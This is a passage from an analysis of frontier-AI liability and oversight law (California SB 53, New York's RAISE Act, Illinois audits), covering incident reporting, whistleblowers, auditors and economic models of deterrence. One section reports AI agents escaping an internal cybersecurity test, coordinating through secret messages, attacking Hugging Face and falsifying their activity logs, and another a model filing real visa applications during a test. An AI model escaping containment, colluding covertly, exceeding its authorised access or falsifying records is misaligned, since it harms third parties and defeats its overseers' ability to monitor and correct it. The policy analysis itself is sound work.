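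Ball responds that certifiers would revise their standards faster than a government agency could, and could withdraw protection from a developer that broke them. His exception for gross negligence would also remove protection from some developers that ignored an obvious problem. An early version of SB 813 went further by requiring certifiers to define which changes to a model would need a new certificate. It would also have let the state revoke a certifier's designation if new technology made the certifier's methods obsolete.

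SB 3444 has much weaker protection against outdated practice. It doesn't require developers to revise their frameworks, and a developer can rely on an earlier evaluation if it reasonably foresees no material difference in the new model. The RISE Act's 30-day deadline is better, but a developer could meet it by disclosing a dangerous failure without fixing it.

### Victims without compensation

When a safe harbour defeats a valid claim, someone other than the developer bears the loss. Ball responds that tort law compensates people poorly anyway. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort suits, with most of the rest going to lawyers and administration. Victims receive about 85 percent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

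At those rates, the victims of the attack would receive about $150 million of a $300 million award, or $255 million if the $300 million were paid through a scheme like the one for vaccines. Under Ball's safe harbour, they would receive nothing from the developer. The figures are a good argument for a cheaper way of paying victims, but his proposal doesn't include one. He would say that the system should prevent harm, but that does little for the people it fails to protect.

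Ball also offers a less generous version of his safe harbour, which would apply in full only below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that limit, the developer would have either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. This version is almost the reverse of SB 3444, which protects developers only when the harm is enormous.

Ball's limit would give developers more reason to prevent the worst disasters, but smaller groups of victims would still have no claim against a careless developer. He also considers a rebuttable presumption for all claims, which would let victims with good evidence recover damages. However, he thinks some developers might then decline to join. Legislators could instead keep the full safe harbour and require certified developers to pay into a compensation fund. Neither Ball's proposal nor SB 3444 includes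 such a fund.

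## How a false statement or a breach comes to light

A developer deciding whether to lie about its tests will consider how likely anyone is to find out. Suppose a company's framework promises ten days of testing for biological risks, but the company stops after two, releases the model and announces that it followed its framework. Both the shortened testing and the false announcement break California law, but the proof is in test logs and staff messages that only the company holds. The state might learn of the breach from a whistleblower, an incident report, an outside audit, or its own inspection of the company's records and models.

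### Whistleblowers

If executives say that a test was completed when it ended early, the people who ran it know the statement is false. They may also know whether anyone warned the executives. An outsider would struggle to find out about a warning, which matters because a company can defend a false statement under SB 53 as honest and reasonable.

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a safety employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the act or a substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The state keeps safety employees' reports out of its public records, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

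Illinois protects employees who report a violation of its act or conduct that creates a substantial public safety risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell staff about their rights, according to National Law Review. The bill also extends the state's general Whistleblower Act to good-faith reports of violations (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). New York's amended act has no whistleblower protections of its own (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). Employees there have to use the state's general labor law.

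Anonymity does little to protect a whistleblower if only six biologists knew how long the tests lasted. The state laws also pay whistleblowers nothing, whereas the False Claims Act gives them a share of any money recovered. And a whistleblower can't report a problem that nobody at the company has noticed.

### Incident reports

All three laws require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The New York State Senate's text, which uses the same definition as California's, lists four kinds:

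- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception

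Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed, so the company that cut its testing short would not have to report anything unless its model later contributed to a disaster.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | Developers must; the public may | Developers must; the public may | Developers must |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
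| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Who receives normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exemption for specified information |
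| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

Illinois sends each report straight to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue over it. New York's office must consider passing reports on to the Attorney General but may decide not to. California may share reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

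The public will see only yearly summaries that combine incidents and leave out names. California's begin in January 2027, according to the California Legislature, and New York's begin a year later. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid and protects details that attackers could use. It also means an employee or researcher who knows what happened can't compare it with what the company told the state, or notice that the company reported nothing.

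### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents is the best test of these reporting rules so far. The agents reached the internet by exploiting a software flaw in an internal cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a board where they left each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

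The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to a technical report OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI made this finding public before the end of July. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a report based on access that OpenAI had agreed to give them.

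California officials decided that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report any of this. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later said SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

That conclusion is open to dispute. Nobody reported injuries or anything close to $1 billion in damage, so the argument for a duty to report rests on the clause about deception. The agents deceived OpenAI by falsifying logs. The clause makes an exception for evaluations designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. The state's better argument is that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, though that is debatable because hundreds of agents escaped a test and attacked another company together.

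If the attack had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have been 4 August, counting from the day OpenAI identified its agents. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May, so a state could have argued that the reporting period began much earlier.

The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. New York's would probably have made little difference, because it uses the same definition. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because the bill did not require anyone to have been harmed first. Its final text would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting without a user's request.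 OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53.

OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A company can notify a regulator when its duty is unclear, so the notification doesn't prove that EU law required it.

Federal law does not generally require companies to report dangerous behavior by an AI model. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* describes some narrower rules that might apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but OpenAI was still privately owned. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks, but those laws would not cover a model's escape that exposed no such data.

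GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, finds that the public learned of the year's incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. It recommends that governments extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. A testing incident that Anthropic disclosed in October supports this recommendation. A model was supposed to fill out a practice version of a US government form. When that version failed to load, the model used the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. No state's definition would plausibly cover the episode, because the department processed none of the applications, but it shows that a model can mistake a real system for a test.

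### What happens after a report

The state learns from an incident report that something went wrong. To decide whether the company also broke its framework or lied about it, the state needs to know what staff did and what they knew at the time. LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require incident reports but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep.

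New York's act requires an incident report to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may add to the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. The act also requires developers to keep any information they redact from published documents for five years. That preserves the full text of a safety framework, but a company can delete test logs that it never put in a published document.

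An investigator looking into an attack like the one on Hugging Face would want the exact version of the model, its instructions, the agents' messages, and network records from a system the agents could not alter. A company that routinely deletes these records after 30 days might have nothing left by the time a state asks for them. Ordinary litigation rules require companies to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but a company may not expect one over a near miss. The risk of losing evidence is greater if the agents have tampered with the logs.

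Nobody with legal powers set the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the policy group Encode AI, praised their report but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when. An Attorney General would have to establish both to prove that the company knowingly made a false statement.

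Kara recommends that governments require independent investigations of serious incidents and specify which data developers must preserve. He also suggests testing safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. A frank report can become evidence against the company that files it, so without protection its lawyers will tend to read the definition of an incident narrowly. Legislators would have to word such protection carefully, or a company could use an early report to escape the consequences of a previous lie.

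### Whether anyone checks compliance with SB 53

Whistleblowing and incident reporting both depend on someone deciding to speak. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 gives the state "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It expects the state to catch only fairly egregious violations. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

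Defenders of SB 53 call its approach "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar led that report after the veto of SB 1047. Ziosi and colleagues developed the idea for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026. They argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because rules written too early may lock in ineffective practices, but waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 requires companies to disclose what they do and what they find, which gives legislators better evidence for the next law.

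This is a good argument for requiring disclosure, but it depends on the disclosures being true. The 2025 report itself said that transparency alone was insufficient, citing how tobacco companies had distorted public understanding of the evidence, and called for independent verification. SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Outsiders can compare a company's framework with its transparency reports, so they would notice if it promised ten days and reported two, but they would miss the same breach if it falsely reported ten. Ziosi and colleagues also say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

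### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois has done the most to fill this gap. Its yearly audits start on 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of a company becoming a large developer. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. The audit covers both compliance and the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send both to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

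An auditor with access to the logs would probably catch the two-day test even if nobody complained. But she might catch it late, because a company could release a model in January and have its audit in December. She also sees only the records the company has kept and shows her.

It is also unclear who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the act describes "a profession that does not exist". Accounting firms know how to run an audit but have little experience with tests for biological risks, while research groups that run such tests have rarely had to certify a company's compliance with a statute. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the law, so it would be hard for them to say that Illinois forced the system on them.

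Other states may follow. A New York bill from May 2026 would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act, but it was still in committee that summer, according to Smith Moses' *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license AI auditors.

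### California's register of auditors

California doesn't require large developers to undergo audits, but it has passed rules for auditors. Under AB 1405, the Government Operations Agency must set up a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The act's text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) doesn't require them to pass an exam, but they must describe their methods and the standards they apply. The register must include a statement that listing an auditor is not a state endorsement.

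In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the company followed its own safety protocols, describe any deficiencies, and identify any evidence or systems the auditor could not examine. An auditor working under limits like those OpenAI set in the Hugging Face investigation would have to disclose them. But the act requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, so the state may never see it. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least 10 years, which would preserve some evidence for a later investigation.

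### When the audited company pays

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who finds too much. AB 1405 bars auditors from taking on an audit if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest, since otherwise the rule would disqualify nearly every paid auditor. The act also bars auditors from reviewing their own work, and from assigning anyone who had a significant role in the audited activity at the company during the previous 12 months.

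The act's rule on auditors' future jobs is weaker. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining the audited company for a year after the audit. The final act only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired later still has a reason to please the company.

Supporters of audits reply that auditors have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition, which advised on the bills, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. The example also supports the opposite conclusion, because the risk of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving the books.

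SB 1047 proposed penalties for auditors who knowingly misreported. These would have deterred an auditor who found the two-day test from hiding it, but an auditor who never opened the logs would not have known about the test. Under AB 1405, members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. AB 1405 also requires auditors to have the necessary expertise and follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist, so the agency could in principle act against a careless auditor as well as a dishonest one. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give them notice and a chance to contest the removal or fix the problem.

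A state could avoid much of the conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and charging the companies for them. New York already charges large developers for the running costs of its new office, so this would not be a major change.

### A regulator's own access

A regulator that can examine a model and its records can repeat a company's tests and compare the results with the published ones, without waiting for a tip or trusting an auditor the company chose. The EU's AI Office can do this, but SB 53 does not give any California agency the right to test a model. The Attorney General can demand records in an investigation, but needs some reason to open one.

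New York's office is in a slightly better position, because it can make rules and already requires each large developer to name a contact who receives its inquiries. But the provision on contacts doesn't list any documents the company must hand over, so a lot will depend on the rules the office writes.

Access also does little good if officials can't interpret what they find. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Even a small team could tell from a set of logs whether a test lasted two days, but judging whether ten days would have been enough takes much more expertise.

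### The White House accord

The federal government has tried to get similar checks through a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies would "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

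The government's demands for incident reports have a similar weakness, because a company would not break any federal statute by ignoring them. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for reporting them. Three federal agencies then published practices, also voluntary, for preparing for and responding to incidents during training.

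A developer that was not complying would take a greater risk if it claimed that it was. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive claims about their safeguards. In California, a large developer that falsely announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls on catastrophic risk could also face a penalty under SB 53, but only if someone told the state that no audit had taken place.

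## How each regime changes a developer's incentives

Before spending money on safety, a developer weighs the chance of getting caught, the cost of a breach or an accident, and how much of that cost would fall on others. Economists had worked out how lawsuits and regulation affect this calculation decades before frontier models existed.

### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared lawsuits with regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He considered whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run. Lawsuits work well when companies understand their own risks best, because companies then decide how much care to take. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the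 harm or would probably escape a suit, because a safety rule applies either way. Shavell concluded that lawsuits should mainly handle ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need regulation.

A frontier developer knows its model much better than any official, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the regulator knows only the range of risks in an industry, so it sets one standard to suit the average company. Companies with safer products then spend too much on care, and those with more dangerous products spend too little. For example, a rule requiring ten days of biological testing might be wasteful for a model with little ability in biology and inadequate for one that can help a novice with a pathogen.

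But developers don't know everything about the risk either. Shavell extended his model to cover a part of the risk that only the regulator can see. For AI, the regulator might have intelligence about how close a terrorist group is to making a weapon. A developer that underestimates such a danger will take too little care, even if it expects to pay for all the harm. Some dangers may be invisible to both the developer and the regulator. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated compliance systems cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people use a model. That is a good reason not to rely on advance rules alone, but it also weakens the case that developers know the risks best.

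Developers' limited ability to pay damages is a much clearer argument for regulation. A company is judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats this as the classic reason for requiring companies to carry insurance. Even the largest developer could be judgment-proof after an engineered pandemic. A developer's market value would also probably collapse after a disaster, just when victims needed the money.

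In Shavell's model, a company may escape a suit because the harm is hard to trace or is spread thinly over many people. Either problem could stop the clinic in the earlier example from suing.

Lawsuits cost less to administer than regulation, though the difference is smaller in an industry with so few companies. Lawsuits require spending on lawyers and courts, and they take up the parties' time. But as Shavell (2012) showed, courts applying the negligence rule examine a company's behavior only after harm has occurred, whereas regulators normally have to check whether or not anything goes wrong. The saving also lets courts examine each case in more detail. For frontier AI, *Certified Safe* expects regulators to have only a small pool of models to examine, because dangerous models are so expensive to train. Regulators will lose some of this advantage if the number of covered models grows as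 fast as forecasters expect.

On these factors, the case for regulation is strongest for catastrophes. For harms that a developer could easily pay for, regulation's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on victims suing, which some would never do.

### When a precaution pays

In Shavell's model, a company chooses its level of care by adding the cost of care to the damages it expects to pay, and minimizing the total. For a single precaution, this gives a simple condition. A developer that cares only about money takes the precaution if

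c < d × s × min(H, A)

Here c is the cost of the precaution, d is how much it reduces the probability of an accident, and s is the chance that a court would hold the developer liable after an accident. H is the harm and A is the developer's assets. A liable developer would pay min(H, A), the smaller of the two, because it can't pay more than it owns.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a precaution costs $50 million and reduces the probability of a $500 billion accident by 0.001. The developer has assets of $60 billion and a 50 percent chance of being held liable if the accident happens. On average, the precaution saves society 0.001 × $500 billion, or $500 million, which is ten times its cost. But it saves the developer only 0.001 × 0.5 × $60 billion, or $30 million, so the developer doesn't take it.

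The limit on the developer's assets matters more here than its chance of escaping liability. If liability were certain, the developer would save twice as much by taking the precaution, but if it had enough assets to pay for all the harm, it would save more than eight times as much. The table shows the effect of some legal changes. In every row, the precaution saves society $500 million.

| Change to the example | Expected saving in damages | Does the $50 million precaution pay? |
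|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | No |
| Liability becomes certain | $60 million | Yes |
| Insurance adds $60 billion to what victims can collect | $60 million | Yes, if the premium reflects the precaution |
| Both of these changes | $120 million | Yes, if the premium reflects the precaution |
| A safe harbour blocks every claim | $0 | No |

Strict liability would bring s closer to 1, but s would stay below 1 because victims would still have to prove causation. Even with both changes, a developer would refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution, although society would gain $300 million from it.

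Insurance turns a remote loss into a regular premium, which an insurer can lower for a safer developer. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, it has to be compulsory, because a company without the assets to pay a judgment has no reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. The insurer must also be able to tell whether the developer took the precaution, and be willing to sell enough cover for the loss. Regulation can require the precaution regardless of the developer's assets or the insurance available, provided that the regulator knows about it.

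The formula leaves out some reasons for caution. A developer would lose customers and staff after a disaster, and its executives presumably don't want to cause one. The formula also leaves out the profit from releasing a model before a rival does, which gives the developer a reason to be less cautious.

### The size of the penalty

A penalty for breaking a rule can deter a company before any harm occurs, but the company will discount the penalty by its chance of getting caught. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has an annual turnover of $40 billion and a 20 percent chance of getting caught. Under SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation, its expected penalty is at most $200,000. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.2 billion, so the expected penalty would be at most $240 million.

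If the developer saves $50 million by skipping a precaution it has a duty to take, the California penalty is far too small to deter it, because it would come out $49 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. With a fine of 3 percent of turnover, a detection chance of just over 4 percent would make the breach unprofitable. Authorities may well impose less than the maximum, and a California court might count one episode as several violations, but neither is likely to close the gap between the two penalties.

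Legislators can set the size of the penalty independently of the kind of regime. California could fine developers 3 percent of turnover for false statements without writing any technical standards, and the EU could have capped its fines at €1 million. SB 1047 also relied on developers' own plans, but its penalties rose with the cost of training a model. So the fact that SB 53's penalty deters little is not evidence that attestations themselves are weak.

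However, a larger penalty has different side effects under each regime. Under SB 53, a developer that never promised the $50 million precaution faces no penalty for skipping it, no matter how high the cap is. Raising the cap would therefore make developers more careful to keep their promises, but also more cautious about making them. If outsiders wrote the rule, a larger fine would instead give developers more reason to influence its wording.

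### Using both methods

Legislators can also combine the two methods. In Shavell's model, combining them is generally better than using either alone. Each company must meet the regulator's standard and also pay for any harm it causes. Companies with riskier products then take more care than the standard requires, because doing so reduces the damages they can expect to pay. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would need without lawsuits, which spares safer companies some unnecessary expense.

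Liability leads companies to exceed a safety standard only if the threat of damages is strong enough. If victims rarely sue, or if companies have few assets compared with the harm they could cause, liability adds nothing to the standard. For disasters that would cost far more than a developer's assets, the standard should therefore be nearly as strict as it would be without lawsuits. Regulators can leave more to the courts when a typical accident would cost $1 billion and the developer has $60 billion in assets.

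In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) made a different argument for combining liability with regulation. They assumed that companies can always pay and that victims always sue, but that companies can't predict how much care a court will demand. A precaution then reduces a company's expected damages by making an accident less likely and by making a court less likely to find the company careless if one happens.

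The formula above ignores how a precaution affects the developer's chance of being held liable after an accident, which can change the result. Suppose the $50 million precaution halves the probability of the accident from 0.002 to 0.001. Without it, the developer expects to pay 0.002 × 0.5 × $60 billion, or $60 million, in damages. If the precaution also cuts the developer's chance of being held liable from 50 to 10 percent, expected damages fall to $6 million. The developer saves $54 million, more than the precaution costs, so it takes the precaution. But if courts are so unpredictable that the chance of being held liable falls only to 45 percent, the developer saves just $33 million and doesn't take it.

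Companies take too little care when they are very uncertain about what courts will demand, but too much when they are only slightly uncertain, because a little extra care then almost removes the risk of losing in court. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty, and car accidents as an example of slight uncertainty. Frontier AI resembles genetic engineering in this respect, since courts have barely begun to decide what reasonable testing of a model involves.

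A minimum standard helps when companies are very unsure how much care courts will require. In one model, a company knows that courts will never require less than the regulator does and may require more. This makes any given level of care more likely to fall short, so the company takes more care. The best minimum is generally below the ideal level of care, because fear of the courts pushes companies above the minimum. If companies were already taking too much care, a minimum would increase the excess.

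Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later found that the argument needed one additional, mild assumption. The model also leaves out bankruptcy and assumes that the regulator enforces its standard without error, which is a more serious limitation for AI. If developers could go bankrupt, they would have much less reason to exceed the minimum standard, so setting it well below the ideal would be risky where a catastrophe is possible.

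Fatal accidents are another reason to combine liability with regulation, because damages cannot fully compensate someone who has died. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that negligence law alone can be inefficient in such cases if potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk. Chatbot users fit that condition better than the victims of an engineered pandemic, who could do little to avoid exposure.

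### Incentives to confess

A legislature can also reduce the cost of enforcement by giving companies a reason to report their own breaches. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) proposes charging a company that confesses the same amount it would expect to pay if it kept quiet. With a $1.2 billion fine and a 20 percent chance of detection, that would be $240 million. Confessing then costs the company no more on average than hiding the breach, so a slightly lower charge should persuade it to confess. The company's incentive to avoid breaches hardly changes, and the state saves the cost of investigating.

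The model combines this discount with the largest possible penalty for hiding a breach. Threatening prison for false reports makes the scheme even cheaper, because the state can examine fewer companies without weakening deterrence. In the simplest version of the model, everyone tells the truth and nobody goes to prison. Supporters of perjury penalties can therefore argue that the threat can work even if it leads to few convictions.

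The argument is weaker if investigators make mistakes. In the model, every guilty company confesses, so any company the state punishes for a false report is innocent. In reality, many guilty companies would stay silent. But the risk to honest companies is still a good reason to limit criminal penalties to false statements of fact, because an investigator could mistake a disagreement about risk for a lie.

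Kaplow and Shavell also explain why companies stay silent. The discount for confessing may be too small, detection may be unlikely, or the company may not know what it has done. All three could apply in California. SB 53 sets no such discount. If a violation carries a $1 million penalty and has a 20 percent chance of being detected, a company would not pay more than $200,000 to confess. Without routine inspections, the real chance of detection may be much lower. A developer also can't report an attack by its agents until it discovers that they were responsible.

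The discount should also depend on how much investigators already know. A developer that confesses before anyone has traced an attack to its agents saves the state a lot of work and should receive a large discount, while one that waits until the victim has matched the network records should receive a very small one.

### Ignorance, weak promises and missing signatures

A law that punishes developers only for statements they know are false gives them a reason to avoid learning about dangers. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10 percent chance of revealing a danger that would cost $50 million to fix. If the developer had to fix the danger once it was found, the test and any fix would cost $6 million on average, so the developer may prefer not to run the test.

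*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a related incentive to suppress records of danger. It quotes legal guidance for companies whose example is an engineer emailing a supervisor about a potential liability in a design. It also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* as an example of how a company's internal written warnings can help it lose in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in cyber insurance, where companies bury investigation findings because the findings could be evidence of negligence, so other companies can't learn from them.

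Legislators can discourage developers from staying ignorant of dangers by requiring specific tests and records, and penalizing developers that don't have them. Courts can also treat a developer as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that product liability law already treats sellers this way. Treating developers this way would suit civil penalties better than perjury. It would also work best for well-understood tests, since experts may disagree about what a reasonable test for a new danger would have found.

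Developers can also avoid liability by promising little. Letting each developer write its own plan solves the problem of a uniform standard, because the developer can fit the plan to its model. But a developer that cares only about money would promise no more care than it already intended to take. Making the promise binding can stop the developer from taking less care under pressure to release a model, but it does little to make the plan stricter in the first place. Legislators could set minimum content, require plans to be at least as rigorous as those of similar developers, and let an official reject weak ones.

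An officer who risks prosecution may refuse to sign a certificate even if the company has done nothing wrong. The risk would be easier to accept if the certificate covered only facts she could check and protected her if she reasonably relied on her staff. She should also be able to report a problem instead of certifying that there is none, as officers could under the SEC's 2002 order. A missing certificate could then trigger an inspection, so the company would gain nothing by leaving it unsigned.

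### Minimal compliance and influence over standards

When outsiders write the rules, a company can meet the letter of the standard and do nothing more. In Shavell's model, every company does this if regulation is the only source of pressure. A checklist could also discourage developers from inventing better safety practices. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent them, but a developer that already meets the standard gains little from doing so.

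Keeping lawsuits available even against companies that comply gives a developer that knows its model is unusually dangerous a reason to exceed the standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against replacing liability insurance with blanket immunity for certified companies, which would remove that reason. Lawsuits are a weak supplement for catastrophes, because a developer can't pay damages beyond its assets. A regulator therefore also needs a general duty it can enforce when the standard's specific requirements are inadequate, such as the EU's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluation.

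A company can also try to weaken the standard. If its employees persuade a committee to accept two days of testing instead of ten, it saves eight days on every later model without breaking any rule. Developers have influence on such committees because they understand their own risks well and officials depend on them for information. A large developer might instead use that influence to support adding expensive paperwork that does little for safety, if smaller rivals would struggle to afford it.

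Governments can pay independent experts to take part in drafting, publish who proposed each change, and keep the power to reject or replace a weak standard. They can also limit a new standard's legal effect until better evidence supports it, since companies have less reason to fight over a document that doesn't protect them. Giving officials direct access to models would also help, because an official who has watched a model fail on the fifth day of testing is much harder to persuade that two days are enough.

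## What compliance costs and who pays

A law that makes developers more careful also costs them money. The largest cost may be profit delayed or lost because models are released later, which may not appear in any budget. Suppose the company that tested its model for only two days expects the model to earn an extra $1 billion a year in profit. Testing for ten days would delay the release by eight days and postpone about $22 million of profit, on top of what the tests cost. If a rival released a similar model during those eight days, the company might never recover some of that profit.

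### Where the money goes

A developer pays staff to write a safety plan, test models and keep records. It also pays lawyers, and perhaps auditors and an insurer. The state pays officials to read reports and investigate breaches. The two methods of regulation increase different costs.

| Cost | Attestations and lawsuits | Standards-based regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Each developer writes its own plan | Committees write one text, and each developer works out how to apply it |
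| Testing | As much as the plan promises or a jury might expect | As much as the standard requires, even for a model with little dangerous ability |
| Records and legal review | Lawyers check each statement that could be false | Staff collect evidence for each clause |
| Outside audit | Only if legislators add one, as in Illinois | For some products |
| Insurance | Higher premiums if victims can easily sue | Much the same, unless compliance limits lawsuits |
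| Delay to release | Time for the developer's own tests | Longer if an official must approve the release |
| State spending | Low until the state investigates | Higher, because officials need permanent expertise |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* warns that prescriptive rules may fall behind the technology. Outdated rules also cost money, because a company may have to keep paying for tests that no longer reveal much.

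A law adds cost only if it makes a company do something it would not have done anyway. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. In June 2024, the Assembly privacy committee called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to do comparable risk assessments, but it gave no dollar figure. A developer that runs the tests it advertises would pay for little more than extra documents, while one that doesn't would have to start paying for the tests, as legislators intended.

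### Estimates for California

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted much heavier costs. In *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (August 2024), the consultancy Encina Advisors concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industry would close or leave the state. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, publicized the result in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (CalChamber Alert, 2024).

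The study lists what California could lose if companies left, but does not estimate how many would leave or what a developer would spend on compliance. Some of its figures cover far more than AI. The $17.6 billion in capital gains tax came from every kind of investment, and the $1.86 billion in income tax came from a category of scientific research companies that includes AI developers. The study also describes the rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 percent, when it was 132 percent.

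Encina Advisors also argued that startups could not tell whether the bill covered them. Its study quotes a question from an Andreessen Horowitz interview about whether the $100 million threshold included salaries, data and earlier training runs. The June version of the bill counted only the computing power used in training, at average cloud prices, which largely settled whether salaries and data were included. The bill was less clear about earlier runs.

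The official analysis of SB 53 is more useful because it includes staffing figures. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. The department said it could not do the work without extra funding, which gave it a reason to estimate high. Its estimate was also based on the July 2025 text, under which the Attorney General would have received incident reports and, from 2030, summaries of yearly audits. The final law sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and requires no audits, so the department should have less work to do.

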